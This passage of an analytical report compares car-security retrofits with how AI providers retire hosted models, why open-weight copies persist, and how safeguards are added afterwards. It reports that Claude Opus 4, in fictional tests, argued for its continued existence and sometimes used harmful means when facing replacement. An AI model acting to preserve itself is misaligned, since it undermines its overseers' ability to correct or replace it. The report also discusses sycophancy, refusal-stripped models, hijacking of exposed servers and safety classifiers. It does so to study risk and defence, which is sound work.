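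By then JLR had spent £15 million on security updates for older cars and promised more than £1 million for police operations against theft gangs. Billyeald doubts that further improvements in car security will prevent thefts by such well-funded gangs. Glantz and colleagues describe manufacturers as caught in an expensive "arms race" with the gangs. JLR's results suggest that an update can still reduce thefts of the cars that receive it, though perhaps only until thieves find the next flaw.

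### The ban on theft devices

British police still need proof that somebody has used a theft device in a specific offence before they can prosecute. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to change this by making it an offence to make, possess, import, adapt or supply such a device, according to Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last*. While the law was still a bill, the BBC's *Electronic devices used for car thefts set to be banned* reported a maximum sentence of five years in prison for making or selling one.

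The BBC also said that people found with a device would have to show a legitimate purpose. Under the final Act, a defendant needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the legitimate purpose beyond reasonable doubt.

The ban is unlikely to deter a gang that already risks prison for stealing cars. It could do more good by keeping the devices expensive and hard to find, so that joyriders do not get them.

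The ban does not appear to be in force yet, although Auto Express and NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft* both say it is. In late July 2026 the official text still showed no start date for the section on the burden of proof. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence takes effect only when a minister makes regulations to start it. The law firm DWF also listed the measure in July as awaiting commencement, and the government does not seem to have announced a date since.

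## Hosted AI models: how fast providers retire old versions

Hyundai, Kia and Jaguar Land Rover could protect a car already sold only if its owner brought it in. The provider of a hosted AI model can retire an old version without its users doing anything, so the provider mostly decides how long old versions last. Three large providers, OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), publish their retirement dates.

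### Fifteen versions and their dates

The table below covers 15 versions released between March 2023 and November 2025. The dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's release notes for developers. OpenAI has since added the January 2027 dates, and the dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro's withdrawal come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. All the dates apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Consumer apps such as ChatGPT have separate timetables.

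| Version | Released | Notice given | Retired | Life in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14 Mar 2023 | 26 Sep 2025 | 26 Mar 2026 | 36 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 13 Jun 2023 | 22 Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 13 May 2024 | 22 Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | due 14 Jan 2027 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | due 14 Jan 2027 | 21 |
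| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | due 11 Dec 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 30 Jun 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024) | 20 Jun 2024 | 13 Aug 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 |
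| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 23 Nov 2026 | due 22 Jan 2027 | 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | 24 Sep 2024 | not listed | 29 Sep 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 18 Feb 2026 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 2 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17 |

For OpenAI and Anthropic models, the release date used here is the one in the version's technical name, which can be a few weeks too early. Claude Opus 3, for example, has 29 February 2024 in its technical name, but Anthropic released it in March.

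The median life of a version is 16 months, whether we count the four still in service at their present ages or at the ages they will reach on their retirement dates. The shares still in service at each anniversary are as follows.

| Time since release | Versions still served | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Two years | 4 of 15 | 27% |
| Three years | 2 of 15 | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 lasted a full year only if we count from the date in its name. The two-year figure depends on providers retiring GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, none of which is two years old yet, on the dates they have announced.

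The choice of versions also matters because it favours well-known models, and some cheap, less prominent ones lasted longer. Claude Haiku 3 ran for 25 months and the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for 33. All eleven versions that Anthropic has retired since the start of the Claude 3 family had a median life of 14 months. This roughly matches what Anthropic tells its users, which is that it has deprecated most models around a year after release.

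Providers will have retired half of the 15 versions within about 16 months of release, whereas the number of British vehicles without an immobiliser took five years to halve after 1997.

All four versions that reached two years belong to OpenAI, but OpenAI is retiring newer models sooner. The longer-lived GPT-4 version lasted 40 months and each GPT-4o version 29, while GPT-4.1 is due to last 21 and GPT-5 16. Dates announced early can slip. In June 2023, OpenAI said it would retire the March 2023 version of GPT-4 no earlier than June 2024, and it did so 21 months after that date.

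### Why providers are in a hurry

AI models go out of service much faster than cars, probably mainly because keeping an old model costs its provider money, while keeping an old car usually saves its driver money. Each version in service needs computers with its weights loaded and ready to answer, even if few people use it, and those computers could be running a newer model. Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of serving models are roughly proportional to the number served. It retires old models to make room for new ones.

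Retirement therefore does not depend on anyone deciding that an old version is dangerous. This is convenient while computing capacity is scarce, but the pressure to retire old versions would weaken if serving them became cheap. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available again some day.

Google's recent models have had much shorter lives than any in the table. It released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August, and had replaced both by 8 October, when Gemini 3.7 Flash was eight weeks old. Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October and described by Google as its most capable model at the time, is due to be retired on 15 December, after nine weeks. These models are too new for the table. Adding them alone would make hosted models look more short-lived than they are, because every general release Anthropic made in 2026 is still in service.

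Google was able to move so fast partly because it now often redirects requests for a retired version to a newer model. A program that requests Gemini 3.7 Flash gets an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its owner may not notice. When Anthropic retires a version, any program still requesting it gets an error message and stops working until somebody updates it. Like an immobiliser that sets itself, Google's redirect needs no action from the user, so even customers who never read announcements get the newer model's safeguards.

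The substitution can cause problems. According to Releasebot, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026, and the newer model does not accept some settings that programs written for the old one may use. Customers also pay the new model's prices.

### Why old versions persist

Providers announce most retirements in advance because their customers have built products on particular versions. A business can usually specify a dated version in its software, so that the model stays the same when the provider releases a new one. Suppose an insurer has spent three months testing a prompt that sorts customers' letters into 12 categories. A newer model may be better at nearly everything and still sort some letters differently, and the insurer would have to repeat the tests to find out. A developer on OpenAI's forum warned in *About the Deprecations category* that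 even small changes to a model can break some products.

Keeping a model version fixed is good for reliability, but it slows the spread of safeguards because customers don't benefit from a safer successor until they switch. Anthropic and OpenAI both advise customers to test a replacement before the old version is retired. This is sensible, but it means each retirement creates work that customers would like to put off.

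Some customers have more specific reasons to stay on an old model. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app says the app must process its data in Canada. Google offered the old model there, but the recommended replacements seemed to run only in the United States, the European Union or an unspecified location worldwide. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users*, another customer wanted to keep the 2.5 models because they included free web search and the newer ones did not.

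A retirement date ends general access to a model, but a few customers may still be able to use it. OpenAI may sell a developer dedicated computing capacity to keep using a model after its official shutdown. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, large organisations and universities can turn some older models back on in ChatGPT for a limited time. Google Cloud offers extensions through a scheme called Extended Lifecycle Access.

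#### Notice periods

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for a generally available model, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, which are trial releases. Anthropic promises 60 days for publicly released models, down from a minimum of six months in an older copy of its *Model Deprecations*.

Google gave customers more than three months to leave Gemini 2.0 Flash and will give them two weeks to leave Gemini 4 Argon. The retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro was particularly confusing. Google Cloud had moved it to 16 October 2026. On 18 September Google told users of its separate developer service that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay "until further notice", but closed them to anyone who had not actively used them before. On 2 November it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro with 29 days' notice.

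Closing an old version to new users is a useful halfway measure, which OpenAI took with the first GPT-4 more than two years before retiring it. Existing products keep working, while the number of people who can reach the old model stops growing. Malicious users who already have access keep it, but anyone looking for an old, weakly protected version will find it harder to get one.

#### Resellers with their own dates

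Many businesses use models through a cloud company instead of the developer. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude models on Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, and Google does the same for the Claude models it manages on its cloud. A Claude version can therefore remain available from these resellers after Anthropic retires it, so the table may understate how long their customers can use each version.

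Resellers can also retire a model sooner than its developer does. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a tracking site, Microsoft scheduled standard GPT-4o deployments to retire on 31 March 2026 and the other types on 1 October, with automatic upgrades for standard customers from 9 March. OpenAI itself will still be serving two versions of GPT-4o in January 2027. Schedules can differ even within one company. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* shows that the company's cloud business was due to retire the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro exactly a year after release, five days before its developer service did.

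### The long retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT in 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI has been withdrawing it from one group of users after another since August 2025.

| Date | Who lost access |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | ChatGPT users, though paying users soon got it back |
| 13 February 2026 | Paying ChatGPT users |
| 17 February 2026 | Developers using the version named after ChatGPT |
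| 3 April 2026 | Organisations using it in customised versions of ChatGPT |
| 23 October 2026 | Developers using the version of May 2024 |
| 14 January 2027 (planned) | Developers using the versions of August and November 2024 |

The August withdrawal came without notice. Willison (2025) describes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* how each ChatGPT account lost the older models when it received GPT-5, and how old conversations reopened in the new model. Users complained loudly. Some relied on GPT-4o for creative writing, role play or emotional support and found its successor a poor substitute. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. Altman said that if OpenAI ever deprecated it, users would get "plenty of notice".

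OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice when it announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it was doing so because newer models had gained the qualities people missed and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The group was larger than that percentage suggests. A Wall Street Journal report published by To Vima estimates that it could number hundreds of thousands of people. The 0.1 per cent is a share of all users, but only subscribers paying at least 20 dollars a month could select GPT-4o, and they had to do so in a sub-menu for each new chat. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be two per cent of those who could select the model. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the retirement.

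Little changed for developers in February. They lost the version that tracked ChatGPT's own but kept the dated versions, the last of which will remain available until 11 months after paying ChatGPT users lost theirs. Willison had predicted in August that determined users might move to other companies' chat services that ran GPT-4o through the API. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some were making their own by February. Removing a model from an app will mostly affect people who don't much care whether they keep it. Those who care enough can use the model wherever a provider still serves it, and so could anyone who wanted an old version for a worse reason.

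### How much people use old versions

Like the count of Hyundai and Kia models with immobilisers, a count of versions does not measure how much each one is used. The table gives each version one row, whether it carries a thousandth of a provider's traffic or half of it.

None of the three providers' retirement lists shows how much traffic each version still receives. OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o is an exception, but it covers only ChatGPT. OpenAI described a group of older models that it deprecated in September 2025, including the first GPT-4, as having "declining usage" but gave no numbers.

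The limited evidence suggests that when a provider changes the default model, use shifts well before the old model is retired. Willison thought many people had stayed with GPT-4o because it was ChatGPT's default. Once GPT-5 and its successors became the default, nearly everybody used them, although paying users could still go back. A change of default does not affect businesses that use a fixed version, so old models probably stay in use longer in commercial products than in chat apps. Only the providers have the data to check this, and the same data would show whether people who misuse models prefer old ones.

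### Keeping a model without serving it

Anthropic has done more than the other two to preserve old models. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of any it used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and record any preferences the model expressed about future models, but it did not promise to act on them. Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses in a trial interview included requests for a standard interview procedure and for more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a procedure and a support page.

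It gave four reasons why retirement has costs:

- Some users find a particular model especially useful or likeable, even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers lose the chance to study old models and compare them with new ones.
- Some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when faced with replacement.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of the four.

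The third reason for preserving models is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when told it would be taken offline and replaced, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes turned to harmful ones when the scenario left no ethical option. Anthropic hopes models will find retirement less threatening if it does not mean deletion. The idea is plausible and easy to try, but the announcement cites no test of whether such a promise changes what a model does.

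The research argument is easier to accept. To find out whether safeguards have improved, researchers must put the same questions to old and new versions, which they cannot do once the old ones are gone.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users of the Claude app can still choose it and that developers can apply for access, which the company intends to grant liberally. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in writing about subjects of its own choosing, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter for its essays. The Decoder saw this as another sign that Anthropic can't stop humanising its models. Anthropic has not promised the same treatment for other models.

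The table therefore lists Opus 3 as retired after 22 months, even though thousands of people may still be able to use it. Security depends on whether a model is being served. If its weights are only stored, attackers can't get it to write fraudulent emails, and they can't hijack products that run on it. Storage costs little, and the main remaining danger is theft of the weights, which a provider must guard against for its current models anyway.

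Most of the reasons for preserving a model can be met by storing it, or by storing it and giving researchers occasional access. Only users' attachment requires keeping the model in public service, and it conflicts most directly with the case for switching old versions off.

#### The case for switching off

Every old version that a provider keeps in service gives people who misuse models a way to avoid newer safeguards. It is also another system that the provider has to defend. When somebody discovers a new way round a model's refusals, the provider must test it on each version in service and block it wherever it works. Retiring a version ends both problems for that version, at least on the provider's own computers.

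One good objection is that an old model is usually less capable, so it may be of little use for the most serious kinds of harm, such as finding new flaws in well-defended computer systems. But this doesn't help where the old model is already good enough, as it would be for writing scam messages. Another good objection is that the provider still supervises a hosted model and can add filters, watch for abuse and close accounts. A user who loses an old hosted version may turn to a downloaded model, which nobody supervises.

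Limited access seems the best compromise for a model such as Opus 3. If developers need the provider's approval to use it, researchers can continue their work and a stranger cannot pick the weakest version from a menu. Anthropic only partly limits access in this way, since any paying user of its app can choose Opus 3 without applying.

### Has safety ever been the reason?

OpenAI's policy allows it to shorten the usual notice if safety or legal compliance requires it. The company is technically able to retire a model within days, as it showed in March 2023 when it gave users of its Codex programming models three days' notice.

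The clearest example of a withdrawal for bad behaviour is OpenAI's reversal of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update made the model so sycophantic (prone to flatter and agree with people) that users began baiting it into ridiculous praise. However, OpenAI was withdrawing a recent update rather than an old model, and the March version it restored was still sycophantic.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, citing low use and better successors. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that officials had also found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. By then a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. The Human Line Project, a support group, said that most of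 the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. These are allegations and self-selected reports. GPT-4o was also the most widely used model for much of the period, so it would appear in many cases even if it were no worse than others.

In October 2025, Altman said publicly that GPT-4o was harming some users, and in the same session he promised that paying adults would keep it for the time being. Some users credited it with saving their lives. One critic quoted by VentureBeat took the campaign to save the model as evidence against it, arguing that people resisted its retirement because it was so good at pleasing them. Attachment alone does not prove that the model was harmful, since people also protest when a company discontinues a harmless product. But the users most at risk from a model may be the ones who fight hardest to keep it, a problem that old cars never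 posed.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 21 months after its release, so even if safety was part of the reason, the retirement was not early. OpenAI has also kept the model available to developers for longer than most models in the table. That may be defensible, because the reported harm came mainly from long personal conversations in the app. A program that uses GPT-4o to summarise invoices does not carry that risk, although the companion apps that some users built with it do.

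In October 2026 OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o. That is half its stated minimum for generally available models. OpenAI gave no reason, so customers cannot tell whether the shorter notice reflects a safety or compliance concern or a shortage of computers.

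## Open-weight AI models: copies that no one can withdraw

OpenAI is due to retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, but models of about the same ability will remain in circulation. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 152 on an index of overall capability from the research group Epoch AI, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Moonshot can take down its download page, but it cannot withdraw the copies on other people's computers.

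### Why there is no scrapyard

The older a car is, the more likely it is to be taken off the road, because parts wear out and repairs eventually cost more than the car is worth. Model weights do not wear out, so a copy downloaded ten years ago still works exactly as it did then.

Keeping a copy costs almost nothing. A model with eight billion parameters, a popular size, takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Many people use compressed versions, which store each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the same model takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

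When a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently gives up the power to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI also counts this permanence as a benefit, because no provider can change or deprecate the model. A business that has tested its prompts on such a model never has to retest them because a provider has retired it.

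Deleting a model's page stops downloads only from that page. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, that somebody had altered to remove their refusals. One account, which had published 936 compressed copies, disappeared from the site after the researchers collected their data. The paper says the copies persist elsewhere, which is very likely, but it does not report how many of the 936 a user could still find.

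People also upload new copies of old models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranked the models added to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, came second and fifth.

Copies go out of use when their owners lose interest or need the disk space. But a model that hardly anybody uses is still available to anyone who wants it, unlike a scrapped car or a retired hosted model.

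### Old models in the download counts

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists the ten language models in each size class with the most downloads up to 23 May 2026. The table groups the ten from the most-downloaded class, seven to nine billion parameters, by year of release.

| Year of release | Models in the top ten | Total downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 90 million |
| 2024 | 6 | 432 million |
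| 2025 | 2 | 128 million |
| 2026 | 0 | – |

Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, leads the list with 152 million. Llama 2, from 2023, is still in ninth place. These totals are cumulative, which gives older models an advantage. Among the largest models, those with more than 250 billion parameters, three of the top ten came out in 2026. People who want the most capable open model evidently switch quickly, while small models that run on ordinary computers stay popular for longer.

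The most downloaded models look even older when every kind of model is counted. By August 2026, 13 of Hugging Face's 25 most downloaded models dated from 2022 and none from 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own report. Some of the 13 are probably older than that, because Hugging Face did not record creation dates before 2022.

Many of these old models are of no use to a fraudster. The most popular model in a snapshot from July 2026, with 255 million downloads, is a small program that turns sentences into numbers so that a search engine can compare them. According to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, it had 9.1 per cent of the downloads among the top 3,000 models.

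Downloads are also highly concentrated, though published figures differ on how much. Hugging Face (2026) attributes 49.6 per cent of all downloads to its top 200 models. Longpre and colleagues attribute the same percentage to the 2,875 models that made the top 200 in at least one week between 2020 and 2025. The figure of 200 models looks like a misreading of the 2,875.

### What a download leaves out

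A download is any request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches a model on every run can generate thousands of downloads without anyone using the model. A company can also download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Lambert and Brand add that cloud companies may keep their own copies, and that some people download from other sites.

Longpre and colleagues found that raw download counts favour models from before 2023 because outdated software keeps fetching them automatically. They therefore counted at most one download per user per day, and for many of their results ignored any download more than a year after the model's creation. This is a sensible way to measure popularity, but the one-year cutoff means those results cannot show how long old models stay in use. The method also treats a new copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a new model.

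Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report that people downloaded Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both from 2024, more than 500 million times in 2025 alone.

Download counts don't show how many people have stopped using a model, just as a count of new cars in Britain wouldn't show how many old ones had been scrapped. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) finds that a model's downloads rise sharply after release and then level off, though the pattern fits some models poorly. Downloads could level off because everyone has abandoned the model or because everyone who wants it already has it.

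Other measures give conflicting answers. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, measures how much text open models process. Llama's share of that text fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, but OpenRouter reported only the ten most-used models each month, so zero means that no Llama model made the top ten. In February 2026, 11 per cent of new modified models were still based on Llama.

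A more direct method is to look for the computers that run the models. Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on your own computer, and some owners leave it open to the internet without a password. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports almost daily scans for such servers over the year to February 2026. Models labelled as part of the Llama family made up 46 per cent of those installed, and the standard versions of Llama 3 and Mistral turned up on 360 of the 362 days with data. But a model can sit on a server unused, and people who leave their servers open may not be typical.

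### Old weaknesses under new names

A popular open-weight model soon has thousands of derivatives. Some are fine-tuned for a particular task, some are compressed and some merge the parameters of several models. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer report, counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day in 2026. Outsiders make most derivatives. Of 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to one common format, the Qwen team published only 54, according to The AI Wire.

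A compressed copy behaves much like its original, so a prompt that gets past the safeguards of one will probably get past those of the other. Fine-tuning a model to summarise contracts is no reason to think its old weaknesses have gone. If the original developer corrects a weakness, the correction appears in a new release, and the derivatives stay as they were until somebody rebuilds them. Their names may not show which model they came from. 10a Labs could not identify the original of 6.3 per cent of the repositories in its study.

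That study covers the derivatives that matter most for misuse, those whose makers deliberately removed the refusals. It found 3,471 original models of this kind, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges for the period from January 2024 to early March 2026. People produced about 89 originals a month before a new tool automated the removal, and about 338 a month afterwards. The totals are approximate because the researchers sorted the repositories with an AI model and did not measure its accuracy.

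*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reaches a similar total by a different method, with 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million altogether. Hugging Face had flagged fewer than 17 per cent of them as breaking its content policy.

Removing refusals does not always work completely. The uncensored models that Sokhansanj (2025, summarised by 10a Labs) tested complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. 10a Labs also studied 1,643 applications built on such models and classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious. The rest could have had legitimate purposes, and the largest group were general chatbots.

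### Hijacking and the half-fleet threshold

In the seven countries the Home Office compared, car theft fell steeply once about half of cars had immobilisers. Hijacking could have a similar threshold, because a hijacker, like a car thief, needs to find victims with weak protection.

Suppose 100,000 firms each use an AI model to read their email, and a criminal sends them malicious messages without knowing which models are weak. An attack on a weak model works one time in ten and earns £100, while an attack on a protected model never works. These numbers are invented. The average earnings per message are then:

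£100 × 1/10 × share of models that are weak

| Share protected | Weak models | Earnings per message | Profit if a message costs £5 | Profit if a message costs 10p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | £10.00 | £5.00 | £9.90 |
| 50% | 50,000 | £5.00 | nil | £4.90 |
| 90% | 10,000 | £1.00 | loss of £4.00 | 90p |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10p | loss of £4.90 | nil |

There is a threshold, but where it lies depends on the effort and risk of each attempt. A car thief has to walk up to each car and risk arrest. Sending another email involves almost none of either, so the threshold for hijacking probably lies well above half. It may disappear if attackers can tell which systems are weak, because they will not waste attempts on the others. Anyone who queries an Ollama server can usually find out which version of the program it is running.

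Even without a threshold, each weak system that goes out of use leaves attackers one fewer target, so the fleet's average protection is a useful measure for hijacking. Xu and colleagues' study of Ollama servers gives some idea of how that average changes. They followed servers whose software predated the fixes for five known security flaws. By the end of the study, between 0.43 and 2.90 per cent had upgraded, depending on the flaw, and 30 to 65 per cent had vanished.

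Most of the improvement came from new servers with newer software, much as car theft in Britain fell through new cars rather than retrofits. The share of servers without the fix for one flaw fell from 55 to 24 per cent in seven months, but for another flaw it rose from 7.9 to 9.3 per cent because a version from 2024 remained common. Practically every new British car after the late 1990s had an immobiliser, whereas a new server can run old software or an old model, so the number of weak systems can grow.

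Some of this turnover may not be real, since a server that changes its internet address looks like one departure and one arrival. The flaws are also in Ollama, not in the models. If a server has no password, replacing its model with a safer one will not stop strangers from using the server.

There are fewer exposed systems than headlines suggest, but they have a lot in common. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, counted a cumulative total of 175,108 exposed Ollama servers over 293 days, while Xu and colleagues found only about 13,000 on an average day. Nearly half of the servers in the SentinelLABS study could use tools, such as running code or contacting other programs, so a hijacker might do more than generate text at the owner's expense. The same three model families dominated throughout, and 48 per cent of the servers used the same compression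 format. The SentinelLABS researchers warn that one flaw could affect many servers at once, as a flaw in a shared part did with cars. They do not report finding one, but no central authority could switch the servers off if it appeared.

### One weak copy is enough for misuse

Even if 999 of 1,000 open-weight models refuse to write scam messages, every fraudster can download the one that will, because downloading a model does not use it up. By contrast, only one joyrider at a time could take an unprotected car, and scrapping half of those cars made the rest harder to find.

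Nor is it likely that every model in a large fleet will hold. If each of the 1,000 independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping its refusals, the chance that all of them did would be:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

At 99 per cent each, the chance would be about one in 23,000. Thousands of uncensored models are already on Hugging Face, so the calculation makes no practical difference for the present generation. Training methods that make models harder to tamper with may improve the odds for future releases, but they cannot change copies that people already have.

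The argument is limited because people have to find the weak copy and get it running. 10a Labs found that the number of applications using uncensored models rose when the models became easier to install, before the big increase in the supply of models. One model family powered 30 per cent of the applications, mainly because a popular installer offered it by default. Three accounts had made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, so websites could make uncensored models considerably less convenient by acting against a few publishers. Doing so would also inconvenience lawful users, and other publishers might take over.

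How much making weak models hard to find would achieve depends on the harm. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if it were easy to get, but only 100 would search for one. If each person sent the same number of scam messages, making weak models hard to find would prevent 90 per cent of the scams. If the harm were a biological weapon, any one of the remaining 100 people might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The one-copy argument therefore applies in full to rare catastrophes but only partly to everyday crime, where casual offenders matter more, as they did in joyriding.

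### Do old models become harmless?

An old model's abilities stay as they were at release, while defences improve. Its knowledge goes out of date, and software companies can use newer models to find and fix the flaws it might exploit. Most users move on to newer models, and a criminal who wants the best results will presumably do the same.

People strip the refusals from new open-weight models as well as old ones, which weakens the comparison with joyriding. Thieves chose old cars because the new ones had immobilisers, but somebody who wants a model without refusals has no such reason to choose an old one. The risk of misuse therefore depends less on a model's age than the risk of theft did on a car's, and an old model adds little to that risk as long as a better one is just as easy to abuse.

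Some tasks, however, do not get harder. A model that could fool a pensioner in 2024 with a fake letter from a grandchild can still do so. An old model can also achieve more with better tools, such as a good search engine or a program that checks its output and lets it try again, and cheaper computers allow more attempts. AISI says its tests probably understate slightly what open models can do, because it did not look for the best way to use each one.

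The old models of 2028 will also be much more capable than the old models of today. On Epoch AI's index, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 122, 30 points below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Those of 2028 will include Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, both released in 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the celebrated open model of January 2025, for economically valuable work. It judges that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks for which businesses pay Anthropic.

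Estimates of how far open models lag behind the best closed ones range from three to seven months. The July figure below is from AISI, and the rest are from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Ability | Date of estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Overall | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber attack | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Assembling furniture from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
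| Cyber attack | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. On AISI's tests, open models have gained ground in cyber attack, where they lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's estimates of the overall gap have widened slightly. Some comparisons suggest a longer lag. A contributor to *how far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum discussion, notes that in November 2025 the testing organisation METR rated Kimi K2 about level with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was then nine months old.

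Even a seven-month gap is short compared with the life of a hosted model. If providers keep a leading version for about 16 months, as they typically have, an open model of similar ability will usually be available nine to twelve months before the hosted one retires. Retiring the hosted version still protects its business users from hijacking, but does much less to keep its abilities away from people who want to misuse them.

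Security research shows how a model with fixed abilities can continue to do new harm. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each. A fix reveals the flaw it repairs, and new fixes appear all the time. In 2028 the same weights could still turn that year's fixes into attacks, unless software companies have learned to deliver updates faster or to write code with fewer flaws that GLM 5.3 can exploit.

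Defenders can keep old models too. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026, leading closed models refused to analyse the captured attack code, according to The AI Wire, and the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The attacker only has to download another file, while the hospital has to repair or replace what it already owns, which is the same difficulty that kept unprotected cars on British roads for so long.

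## Safeguards added to AI models already in service

A provider that wants to keep selling an old hosted model can try to make it safer by putting a filter around it, training it to refuse dangerous requests more often, or training it to lose dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. All three are retrofits, like the Hyundai and Kia software, but the provider makes the changes on its own computers, so no customer has to visit a dealer.

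### Filters around the model

A filter, or classifier, is usually a smaller AI model that blocks requests or cuts off answers that look dangerous. It doesn't change the main model's weights, so a provider can add one to a version that customers have already tested.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built one such safeguard. The researchers began with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what to allow and what to block. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example questions and answers for each category, which the researchers had translated and reworded for variety. They trained two filters on these examples. One checks the user's request, and the other reassesses the answer after every word or part of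 a word, so it can stop an answer halfway through.

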